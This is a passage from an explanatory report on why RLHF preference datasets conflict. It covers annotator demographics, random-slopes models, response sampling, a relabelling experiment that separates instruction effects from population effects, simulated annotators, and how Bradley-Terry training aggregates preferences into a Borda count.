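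Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained a model to predict which online comments each of 5,002 annotators would call toxic. The model had a separate final layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. This did not significantly improve the predictions, and assigning people to groups at random worked about as well. But the model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, so demographics might still help predict the labels of people who have not labelled anything yet.

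In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility with 2,614 annotators and five tasks, one of which used DICES. They trained a language model to predict individual ratings from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. For annotators who also appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, but the ID number improved them far more, and using both was no better than the ID number alone. For new annotators, demographics barely improved the predictions.

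The small improvement for familiar annotators came mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes. If only one annotator is a 60-year-old Asian man with a doctorate, his description identifies him, so the model can learn his habits from it without learning anything about older Asian men in general.

These results are compatible with real differences between groups. Suppose 65% of group 1 and 55% of group 2 prefer a refusal. With 1,000 people in each group, the ten-point difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the best guess for a member of either group is that they prefer the refusal, so knowing someone's group doesn't make the guess more accurate. Group membership explains only about 1% of the variance in choices, since the variance between the groups is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and the total variance is $0.6 \times 0.4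 = 0.24$.

DIVE's largest difference is similar in size. If the ratings followed bell curves with equal spreads, a probability of 0.57 would mean that Black and White raters' average ratings were a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Race would then explain about 1.5% of the variation in these two groups' ratings.

The *ecological fallacy* is inferring what individuals do from the behaviour of their group. For example, Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that White annotators are, on average, more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but this does not mean that any particular White annotator will do so.

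Someone who compares whole datasets can commit the same fallacy and draw the wrong conclusion about a group. In this example, the dataset with more young annotators has fewer votes for refusals.

| | Dataset C | Dataset D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of young annotators | 70% | 30% |
| Young annotators who prefer the refusal | 45% | 65% |
| Older annotators who prefer the refusal | 35% | 55% |
| All annotators who prefer the refusal | 42% | 58% |

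In both datasets, young annotators favour refusals more often than older annotators do, by ten points, so it would be wrong to conclude that young people dislike refusals. Reweighting D to C's age mix raises D's rate to 62% and widens the gap between the datasets from 16 points to 20, so the difference in age had been hiding part of the disagreement.

Small differences between groups also limit how much a composition effect can explain. If two groups are ten points apart, and their shares differ between datasets as much as in the first example, the composition effect is only $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ points. Differences in annotators' age, gender or ethnicity are therefore unlikely to explain a large reversal between datasets on their own. The mix of annotators could still matter a lot if the datasets attracted people with different attitudes, because individuals differ much more than demographic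 groups do.

### Which features divide annotators

A developer can look for disagreement between individuals without sorting them into groups first. Movva and colleagues did this for Community Alignment by letting the effect of each response feature vary from person to person. This is a *random-slopes model*, and for annotator $a$ and feature $j$ it is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a} z_j + \gamma \ell), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

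As before, $z_j$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the difference in length, but each annotator now has their own coefficient $\beta_{j,a}$. The coefficients follow a bell curve with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$, so a large $\tau_j$ means that annotators disagree about the feature.

The team first estimated a coefficient for each annotator separately. These estimates would vary even if the annotators had identical tastes, because each made a limited number of choices. The team then estimated how much variation remained after allowing for this noise.

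The table lists the five features that divided annotators most and one that hardly divided them. The last column follows from the bell curve.

| Feature | Mean effect | Standard deviation | Annotators leaning the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions without a broader critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
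| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Annotators differed far more over paragraphs versus lists than over anything else. Most preferred lists, but an annotator one standard deviation above the mean was nearly indifferent (coefficient 0.05), while an annotator one standard deviation below it strongly disliked paragraphs (−0.79). On outdoor activities, 39% of annotators disagreed with the majority, but no one's preference was very strong.

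A stable preference for paragraphs over bullet points would count as a genuine value disagreement under the definition given earlier. But it is a much easier problem than a disagreement about religion, and a developer could deal with it by personalising the format. So before describing a conflict between datasets as a clash of values, it is worth checking whether the groups just prefer different formats.

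Some of the other divisions look more like differences in values. The effect of cultural or spiritual reflections varied significantly with annotators' politics, and the effect of traditional choices that respect authority varied with their country. The preference for paragraphs varied with age, education and gender. Movva and colleagues report only whether these links are significant, so they may be as small as the group differences in DIVE. The analysis also left out non-English conversations, which make up about two-thirds of Community Alignment.

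The shares in the last column depend on the assumption that the coefficients follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that 62% of annotators had a coefficient of −0.45 for sustainability and the other 38% were indifferent. The mean would still be −0.28 and the standard deviation 0.22, as in the table, and annotators would still differ in how much they disliked sustainability content. But nobody would favour it, so the estimate that one in ten does would be wrong.

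### Responses that hide disagreement

Zhang and colleagues compared people's preferences with the responses that language models usually write to find out how much disagreement similar responses can hide. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from Community Alignment's five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses in their own language.

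For each prompt, the team had prepared two responses that took opposite sides on a value, such as secular versus traditional, and one balanced response. The fourth response was a language model's default reply. A choice scored 1 for secular, 0.5 for balanced and 0 for traditional, and each person's score was the average over their choices. The team scored self-expression versus survival the same way.

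In all five countries, the average person was close to balanced, but many people leaned clearly in each direction. Part of this spread is probably due to chance, since each person answered only about seven prompts on each of the two dimensions. Someone who picked randomly among the three prepared responses would often end up 0.15 or more from the middle.

The 21 language models in the study varied much less. Nearly all their English responses leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model output.

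Most developers sample each response independently before asking annotators to compare them, so the responses tend to share the model's usual outlook. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses to a prompt this way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Suppose religious and secular annotators differ by 60 points when a set includes a traditional response, and agree otherwise. Across the whole dataset, they would seem to differ by only $0.15 \times 60 = 9$ points.

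The team's solution is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They asked one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets containing a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a response that emphasises survival values from 30% to 53%. In the example, the apparent difference between the two groups would rise from 9 points to 36 without any change in people's values.

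Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a language model could learn particular values from such data. They took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose the response that better matched a target value. After training on independently sampled responses, models beat their original versions only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated sampling, models trained by fine-tuning won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. The new responses therefore differed enough to teach a value, but because GPT-4o supplied the preferences, the test doesn't show how strongly real annotators would disagree about them.

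Two datasets with the same annotators can therefore show different amounts of disagreement just because developers sampled the responses differently. More contrast between responses is not always better, though. In Community Alignment, for example, it led to responses with unrequested advice about sustainability.

Community Alignment also makes it easier to compare people directly, because at least ten annotators judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM and HH-RLHF have one annotator per prompt. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, so individual tastes are easier to estimate.

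### Missing records, volunteers and small groups

Many datasets lack the information that these checks need. According to Zhang and colleagues, 115 people labelled HH-RLHF, but the public data don't show who gave which label, so nobody can reweight the labels or fit a random-slopes model to them. Even datasets about differences between raters often have incomplete records. In DICES, 44 of the 252 raters did not report their race. Saakyan and colleagues searched more than a thousand candidate records for safety datasets and found only eight with both demographic and geographic information about raters.

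Developers can't reliably fill such gaps with simulated annotators. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four language models could predict the majority verdict in each cultural quadrant. On the only dataset in that test covering all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat a rule that always answers "unsafe".

Even complete demographic records don't explain why people took part. Chatbot Arena's voters are volunteers, and people who dislike refusals may be especially keen to try out different chatbots. Suppose that 60% of young adults favour a refusal on some request, but those who don't are three times as likely to vote on the site. Among young voters, the share who favour the refusal is

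$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 3 \times 0.4} = 33\%$$

Reweighting the site's voters by age would not change this figure, because the young people who vote differ from those who don't. Asking people about attitudes that affect both whether they vote and what they choose, such as how often a refusal has frustrated them, would help more than asking another demographic question.

Small groups also produce imprecise estimates. DICES includes ten Indigenous raters, and Homan and colleagues estimate that those without education beyond high school were about three times as likely as comparable White raters to call content unsafe. But the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7, so the data are compatible with no difference. When ten people split evenly on a comparison, the margin of error on their preference rate is about 31 percentage points. With 100 people it is still about 10 points, as large as many of the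 differences a developer would want to detect.

Splitting annotators into finer groups makes each group more alike but leaves fewer people in it. DIVE's 637 raters average only about 21 per combination of age, gender and ethnicity, and adding education or politics would leave some groups nearly empty. A developer who tests many groups will also find some large differences by chance. It is safer to choose a few groups in advance and recruit enough people for each.

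## Relabelling the same items to isolate values

The most informative experiment has both annotator populations label the same comparisons, drawn from both datasets, under each dataset's instructions. This gives four combinations of population and instructions. Both populations judge every comparison, so a lack of overlap between the original datasets is no longer a problem.

Suppose that each comparison is between a refusal and a compliant reply, and that the shares preferring the refusal are as follows.

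| | Instructions A | Instructions B |
|---|---|---|
| Population A | 70% | 50% |
| Population B | 62% | 40% |

The original datasets could supply only two of these cells, population A under its own instructions (70%) and population B under its own (40%). The 30-point gap between them combines a change of people with a change of instructions. The other two cells separate these changes. Write $p_{gk}$ for the refusal rate of population $g$ under instructions $k$. Then

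$$\text{instruction effect} = \tfrac12\left[(p_{AA}-p_{AB})+(p_{BA}-p_{BB})\right] = \tfrac12(20+22) = 21$$

$$\text{population effect} = \tfrac12\left[(p_{AA}-p_{BA})+(p_{AB}-p_{BB})\right] = \tfrac12(8+10) = 9$$

The two effects add up to the 30-point gap, and most of what looked like a conflict between two groups of people comes from the developers' instructions. The *interaction* is how much one effect depends on the other factor. Here it is 2 points, because the instructions have a slightly larger effect on population B (22 points) than on population A (20 points).

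A researcher can assign instructions to people at random, so the 21 points are an effect of the instructions. The 9 points are a difference between two groups, and because nobody can assign people to populations at random, the cause of that difference is still unknown.

### What else the design can show

The same labels directly test the preference model. Suppose a model trained on dataset A predicts that 85% of population A would choose the refusal on comparisons from dataset B, but only 70% do under instructions A. The model is then off by 15 percentage points for the population it was trained to predict.

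Repeating some comparisons shows how stable the judgements are in each cell. Breaking the results down by topic also helps, because an average difference of 9 points could come from a 45-point difference on a fifth of the comparisons and no difference on the rest.

A large interaction would itself be a useful finding. Rastogi and colleagues found a hint of one in DIVE, where the gap between Black and White raters depended on which question they answered. Detailed rules could also narrow the gap between two groups, since people who follow the same rules will agree even if their own choices would have differed. The 9 points may therefore understate how far the populations differ. A researcher who cares mainly about values should add a third set of instructions that asks people which reply they personally prefer.

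*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an annotation experiment that crossed clear rules with a bonus for accuracy. The bonus raised average accuracy slightly, from 78.2% to 80.1%, and annotators who had both the rules and the bonus reached 87%. That task had correct answers, unlike most preference comparisons, but the result is a reason to pay everyone in the four cells on the same terms.

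The relabelled sample should also include comparisons where the recorded label agrees with the preference model. Relabelling only those where the two disagree will mislead. Suppose 80% of a population would choose response $A$ in every comparison, and the researcher relabels only the ones where the original annotator chose $B$. About 80% of the new labels will contradict the old ones, although the population's preferences haven't changed. Search-engine researchers, who have long checked their relevance judgements by relabelling, sample from both kinds of verdict. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) describes how, for the TREC-4 search evaluation, two further assessors judged up to 200 documents per topic that the first assessor had called relevant and 200 that the first had not.

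### How many labels it takes

With 400 independent judgements in each cell, the 95% margin of error on either main effect is

$$1.96 \times \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{0.7(0.3)+0.5(0.5)+0.62(0.38)+0.4(0.6)}{400}} \approx 0.047$$

or about 5 points. The population effect is then somewhere between 4 and 14 points. The margin on the interaction is twice as large, so an interaction of 2 points could easily be zero.

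These margins assume 400 different people per cell. If 20 people each label 20 comparisons instead, a few unusually strict annotators can shift the average. When each person gives $m$ judgements, and two judgements by the same person have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 2.9. The 400 judgements are then equivalent to about 138 independent ones, and the margin on the population effect rises from 5 points to 8, so the 9-point effect would barely be distinguishable from zero.

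Having each person label under both sets of instructions gives a more precise estimate of the instruction effect, because a strict person is strict under both. The estimate of the population effect doesn't gain the same precision, because it still compares different people. This design also risks carry-over, since someone who has just applied a rule may keep applying it after the instructions change.

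### Why the 9 points are not yet values

Both populations saw the same comparisons and instructions, but they may still have read the requests differently or believed different things about the consequences of answering. People without an opinion may have favoured one option more often in one population than in the other. The populations may also contain different mixes of people, which reweighting can correct for if the relevant characteristics were recorded.

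Philosophers have argued for decades about how to tell a basic moral disagreement from one with a more ordinary explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in ideal circumstances, where nobody lacks evidence, is biased or reasons poorly. Philosophers mostly ask this to find out whether there are objective moral truths. A developer can borrow their list of rival explanations without settling that question. The list includes self-interest, prejudice, lack of reflection and disagreement about facts.

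In the 1950s, Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* recounts. Hopi children sometimes tied birds to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds died, and an informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why, but his informants believed neither that animals feel no pain nor that animals are rewarded in the afterlife. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

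Michele Moody-Adams objected that actions and words take their meaning from the surrounding culture, so an outsider can't be sure that the two groups are judging the same thing. Nisan and Koriat (1989) describe a similar case, a study of Israeli children who shared rewards with a partner. City children divided the rewards according to how much each had produced, while children from kibbutzim, where equality is a central norm, tended to divide them equally. From what the children said, the difference seemed to come from how they interpreted the situation rather than from different moral principles.

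Moody-Adams thought the difficulty might be impossible to overcome. According to the encyclopedia's entry on moral psychology, careful observation and interviews can still reveal a lot about how cultures differ, and if they couldn't, nobody could use such evidence to argue for moral agreement either. This reply seems right for preference data, where a researcher can ask annotators what they took a request to mean.

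John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, with Stephen Stich, rely on a better-controlled case. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent letters to hundreds of American employers from a fictitious job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version he had killed a man in a fight after the man taunted him about sleeping with his fiancée. In the other he had stolen cars when he needed money for his family. Among the 112 replies, Southern employers were more sympathetic than Northern ones to the killer but not to the thief. The theft letter makes the study convincing because it shows that Southerners were not simply more forgiving of everyone.

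Doris and colleagues then consider the rival explanations. People in both regions would presumably agree on what happened in the bar. Southerners seem willing to apply the same standard to strangers, so self-interest is an unlikely cause, and there is no evidence that they reason worse. Doris and colleagues therefore think the disagreement might well persist under ideal conditions, though they call this conclusion tentative.

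Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser reply that the letters show only a difference in how strongly people disapprove of violence, not a real moral disagreement. A similar doubt applies to the 9 points, since most members of both populations prefer the refusal under instructions A. A second objection is that the evidence is arguably too weak to show that the difference would survive systematic reflection, according to the encyclopedia's entry on moral disagreement, which cites Fitzpatrick's *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014).

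Philosophers also dispute how much nonmoral facts matter to moral disagreement. Richard Boyd held that agreement on nonmoral questions would remove almost all ordinary moral disagreement. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, criticises the idea that many false moral beliefs come from ignorance of such facts. With annotators, one can at least find out how much the facts matter for a particular set of comparisons.

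### Supplying the facts

In the earlier dispute over whether a chatbot should state the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, the researcher randomly chooses half of each population to read a short summary of the evidence on what people do with such figures. If the gap between the populations is smaller among those who read it, different factual beliefs caused part of the disagreement.

The researcher also has to ask people what they believe after reading the summary, because some won't trust it. If the two populations still hold different beliefs, a remaining gap between their labels is not evidence of different values.

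This test needs a lot of data because it measures a change in a gap. With 400 independent judgements per cell, its margin of error is about 10 points, so it could not reliably detect a fall in the population effect from 9 points to 3. Reducing the margin to 6 points takes about 1,000 independent judgements per cell.

Asking the same people before and after they see the facts should require fewer annotators than asking separate groups. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI assistants handle personal information, uses a procedure that would work for this. Annotators choose between two responses and explain why before they see an AI-written summary of which pieces of information each response contains, so the summary can't influence their first answer. In a test of factual beliefs, some annotators should choose again without any new information, because some people change their answers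 anyway.

### Asking for reasons

An annotator's reasons can help show which explanation for a disagreement to investigate. Someone who prefers that the model refuse a request about drugs might cite the guidelines, predict that an answer would cause overdoses, or object to drug use whatever its effects. Only the last reason suggests a difference in values, and the researcher should still check that the annotator understood the request.

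Some of this evidence already exists. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators rescored texts where one annotator's score had differed from the average of the other two by more than 50 points out of 100. Each annotator then gave a short interview about what had influenced the scores. Interviews are especially useful for finding where annotators read a criterion differently.

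The reasons annotators give are not fully reliable evidence, however. Some psychologists think people mostly judge by intuition and look for justifications afterwards. An annotator who claims to worry about overdoses may find another objection once the evidence removes that one. It is therefore better to use stated reasons to suggest a cause of the disagreement, and then test that cause with an experiment.

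A forced choice can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable and to briefly justify each answer. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. If each person had been asked to pick one winner instead, some would have picked different responses that they all found acceptable.

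Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% as a sign that several cultural frames are valid at once. The figure is weak evidence for that, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each participant had accepted each response independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-approved responses. Researchers should still ask whether each reply is acceptable as well as which is better, because a gap that appears only in answers about which is better is much less concerning.

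### Coherence and discussion

A difference that comes from values should appear wherever those values are at stake and nowhere else. Nisbett and Cohen's theft letter tested for this. Suppose population B is more willing to let a chatbot write a satirical poem about a politician. The researcher can swap the politician's party and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If population B then prefers the refusal, its annotators are probably favouring their own side rather than being more permissive about satire. A developer may care about partisan loyalty too, but it is a different disagreement from the one the original comparison suggested.

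Having people choose a rule without knowing how it will affect them can also encourage impartiality. *CALMA* (2025) cites research in which this "veil of ignorance" led people to reason more about fairness when choosing values for AI.

Discussion lets people notice facts or inconsistencies they had missed. *CALMA* also describes Wikibench, a system where a community builds an evaluation dataset together and deliberates over uncertain or disputed labels. To apply this method to two populations, researchers would put members of both into small groups, let them discuss a comparison, and then have them vote again. This vote would be private because people may go along with a group without being persuaded. Another vote some weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

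### Evidence short of ideal conditions

No annotator will ever be fully informed, perfectly impartial and free of mistakes, so none of these tests can prove that a disagreement is radical. Philosophers also disagree about what would have to be corrected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement notes that some treat emotion as a distortion and others as a source of moral insight. It concludes that confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical may be premature.

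Evidence can still accumulate. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that a gap reflects values or something else. A gap based on values has a 90% chance of surviving each test, and any other gap has a 40% chance. If it survives three independent tests, the odds that it reflects values are

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.4}\right)^3 \approx 11.4$$

to 1, or a probability of about 92%. Real tests are not fully independent. People who are good at defending an intuition may come through both the questions about reasons and the discussion without changing their minds, so the true odds would be lower. But a developer doesn't need certainty about ideal conditions. It needs to know whether anything it could realistically do, such as clarifying a guideline or supplying a fact, would make the gap go away.

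### When the original annotators are gone

Developers often can't reach the people who labelled a dataset, so the best substitute is a new panel that resembles them as closely as the records allow. Before relying on the panel, the researcher should have it label some of the dataset's own comparisons under the original instructions. If the recorded refusal rate is 70% and the panel's is 69%, the panel is a plausible stand-in on that subject. If the panel's rate is 55%, either its members differ from the original annotators or opinions have changed since the original labelling. The comparison should use rates because individual labels are too noisy.

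Matching panels on demographics alone may not make them similar enough. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators label texts differently, compared two statistical models of labels given to the same texts, under the same guidelines, by annotators with similar characteristics. Only about half of the effects it found appeared in both models.

Existing datasets sometimes share part of the design. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations guided by their values. According to *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another dataset for value alignment, Community Alignment's annotators had to pick a subject that mattered to them or reflected their values. Such an instruction covers what to talk about, but not how to judge the replies. PRISM's participants rated each reply on a slider, whereas Community Alignment's annotators picked one of four. The shared instruction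 makes the prompts more alike but doesn't ensure that the labels measure the same thing.

Finding comparable people in the two datasets is also hard. *PLURAL* notes that PRISM leans heavily towards Western countries and has too few people from individual countries to adapt a model to each. The Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people judged are more useful. They fill one column of the four-cell table, and filling the other would require collecting new labels under different instructions.

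### Simulated annotators

A cheaper approach is to have a language model stand in for the missing annotators, usually by adding a demographic profile to its prompt. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of this. It compares 23 models with human ratings, on a five-point scale, of how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite emails are and how intimate tweets are. For each text, it compares the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings with the actual ratings from a demographic group. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls the more probability has to move, and the further it has to move along the scale, to match the group.

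Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Among the 12 models with instruction tuning, which trains a language model to act as an assistant, adding a profile helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The effect also differed between groups, which the average doesn't show. On offensiveness, telling these models to answer as a Black annotator lowered their match with actual Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to another 30% of the ratings being off by one step.

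A simulation could replace people in the four-cell experiment only if it reproduced the differences between groups. The table shows the gaps between the groups' average ratings, in points out of 100, calculated from the figures Occhipinti and colleagues report for humans and for the instruction-tuned models.

| Difference | Task | Real annotators | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | Offensiveness | 7.0 | 10.6 |
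| Black minus White | Politeness | 2.9 | −4.8 |
| Black minus White | Intimacy | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Women minus men | Offensiveness | −0.3 | 4.3 |
| Women minus men | Politeness | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Women minus men | Intimacy | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The simulation got one racial difference about right, exaggerated another by half and reversed the third. It also produced a difference of more than 4 points between women and men on offensiveness, where the real averages were almost identical. That error is nearly half the 9-point population effect. Without human labels, a researcher could not tell which of the six results to trust.

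Profiles did help 10 of the 11 models without instruction tuning. On offensiveness, this was mostly because those models had overestimated it and the profiles tended to lower their ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The strongest current models might do better, but within the tested range, size had almost no correlation with how much a profile helped (0.016). The study covered ratings of single texts in English, not choices between two replies.

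Other recent results are also discouraging. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that demographic profiles often did not significantly improve results on a labelling task in English and Spanish, and sometimes made them worse. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with the annotators of four content-moderation datasets. When it built its model profiles from three of the datasets, the models were consistently furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On the fourth dataset, different models resembled different groups.

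Simulated annotators can still be useful for a pilot. Before anyone pays for human labels, they might reveal a confusing instruction, or comparisons where changing the guidelines is likely to change the labels. But a difference between simulated populations depends on the associations the model has learned about each group, and is not evidence of what people in those groups want.

### The pattern each cause leaves

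The table gives the results to expect if one cause acts alone, but real conflicts usually match more than one column. In the worked example, 21 points of the disagreement come from the instructions and 9 from the annotators. A different mix of annotators can also coincide with different values. The split between inputs and labels can mislead when it relies on coarse descriptions of the text.

| Check | Model error | Unstable labels | Different instructions | Different mix of annotators | Different beliefs or readings | Different values |
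|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the gap between inputs and labels | Mostly inputs | Labels | Labels | Labels | Labels | Labels |
| Retrain on the original annotators' labels for the new comparisons | Contradiction disappears | Contradiction remains | Contradiction remains | Contradiction remains | Contradiction remains | Contradiction remains |
| Ask the same people again | Same answers | Answers change | Same answers | Same answers | Same answers | Same answers |
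| Swap the instructions | No gap between the populations | Little change | Gap follows the instructions | Gap follows the people | Gap follows the people | Gap follows the people |
| Reweight to a common mix | No effect | Usually no effect | No effect | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Supply facts and ask for reasons | No gap to explain | Vague or changing reasons | Reasons cite the guidelines | Gap remains until reweighted | Gap narrows, or reasons reveal different readings | Gap remains, and reasons cite different priorities |

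## What to do once the cause is known

Each cause of a conflict between datasets has its own remedy, which usually does little for the other causes.

| Cause | Remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model error on unfamiliar comparisons | Label more comparisons of the new kind, or give similar ones more weight | The original population of annotators, or some overlap |
| Unstable labels | Ask the same people again and discount answers that change | Access to the annotators |
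| Different instructions | Put one question to both groups, or keep the labels apart as answers to two questions | Both sets of guidelines |
| Different mix of annotators | Reweight both datasets to one population | Records of who the annotators were |
| Different beliefs or readings | Supply the facts or clarify the request | New labels |
| Different values | Decide whom the system should serve | Somebody with the authority to decide |

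### Repairing the data

More labels fix a reward model's errors only if they cover the comparisons it gets wrong. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves an upper bound on a reward model's error when a chatbot's responses differ from those in the reward model's training data. The bound depends on the error on the training distribution and on a coefficient that grows with the distance between the two sets of responses. Collecting more comparisons like the old ones can reduce only the error on the training distribution.

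If the old data include some comparisons of the new kind, a developer can give them more weight. Suppose that 80% of the old comparisons are ordinary requests and 20% are borderline, while the new dataset has equal numbers of each. The weight for each kind is its share of the new data divided by its share of the old data, so ordinary requests get 0.625 and borderline ones get 2.5. Unequal weights make estimates less precise, and 1,000 comparisons weighted this way give about as much precision as 640 with equal weights.

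*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a compromise, which is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, borderline requests count for a third of the total instead of half, and the 1,000 comparisons are worth about 900. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that full weighting can be unstable in finite samples, and that choosing a single power ignores uncertainty about how much to correct. Weighting can't help with a kind of request that is missing from the old data.

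When two datasets conflict because their annotators were given different instructions, it helps to have the same text labeled under both sets of instructions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses a version of HH-RLHF with synthetic labels added, so that the helpfulness half also has harmlessness labels and vice versa. A model can then learn how the two standards differ on the same prompts. Synthetic labels are fine for testing a method, but a developer who wants to know what people prefer would need to collect labels from people.

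### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A developer who mistakes a model error for a difference in values may poorly serve people who never disagreed. In the earlier example of a length shortcut, a developer who builds a terser chatbot for the second group deprives them of information they wanted, and the original model keeps rewarding length.

The opposite mistake, treating a real disagreement as distribution shift, wastes money. In the bomb example, where two populations disagree about refusals, a developer who blames unfamiliar inputs might buy 100,000 more labels from the first population at $0.50 each. That would cost $50,000, and the model would still contradict the second population as often as before.

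If a system mistakes unstable choices for values, it will personalise to noise. Suppose a chatbot has each user choose between a list and a paragraph 16 times, and permanently adopts either format if the user picks it at least 12 times. A user who chooses at random has about an 8% chance of triggering the rule, so among 1,000 users with no preference, about 77 would get a permanent setting based on chance. This error hardly matters for formatting, but it would matter if the chatbot were inferring people's politics.

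Treating a value disagreement as noise hides the minority's preference. If 70% of annotators prefer a secular reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" and 30% prefer a religious one, the secular reply wins nearly every majority vote that includes enough annotators. A model trained on those labels then predicts that almost everyone prefers the secular reply.

Developers can also mistake instructions for values. A developer who misreads the earlier rule about medical questions this way might release a more restrictive chatbot to people who never wanted one. The reverse mistake is to treat a real disagreement as a fault in the guidelines. Stricter guidelines will then seem to solve the problem. Detailed rules raised agreement in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but there is no reason to think they changed what anyone found hateful.

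### Pooling conflicting datasets

Many developers skip the diagnosis and train one preference model on all the datasets combined. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in the combined data may cancel out or affect the language model in unexpected ways.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained preference models on each half of HH-RLHF and on both halves together. They then gave the models pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

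| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model ranks responses by helpfulness almost as well as the model trained on helpfulness alone, but it ranks the harmful response higher about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. The prompt usually indicates which standard applies, but a jailbreak makes a harmful request look like an ordinary one.

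Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the model's input. In HH-RLHF, the hidden context is which question the annotator was answering. Hidden context can also be the annotator's identity, mood or a fact only they know.

### Borda count

With hidden context, a single set of scores has to combine preferences that conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the data are unlimited and every pair of responses is equally common, ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response.

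Suppose a user asks about the maximum dose of a medicine, and the possible responses are a full answer, a cautious answer with warnings, and a refusal. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them in that order. The other 40 per cent put the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

| Response | Against the full answer | Against the cautious answer | Against the refusal | Borda count |
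|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks the cautious answer first, giving it a 58% chance of beating the full answer, although only 40% of annotators prefer it. Without refusals in the dataset, the full answer would have ranked first. The developer's choice of responses can therefore decide which group's preferred answer ranks first, even if the annotators and their opinions stay the same.

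The cautious answer may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer didn't choose it as a compromise, and might not notice that the training method had produced one.

Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer a refusal to the cautious answer, the cautious answer's count would fall to 40% and the refusal's would rise to 50%. The full answer, their real favourite, would then win with 60%. Paid annotators probably don't think this way, but organised voters on a public website might.

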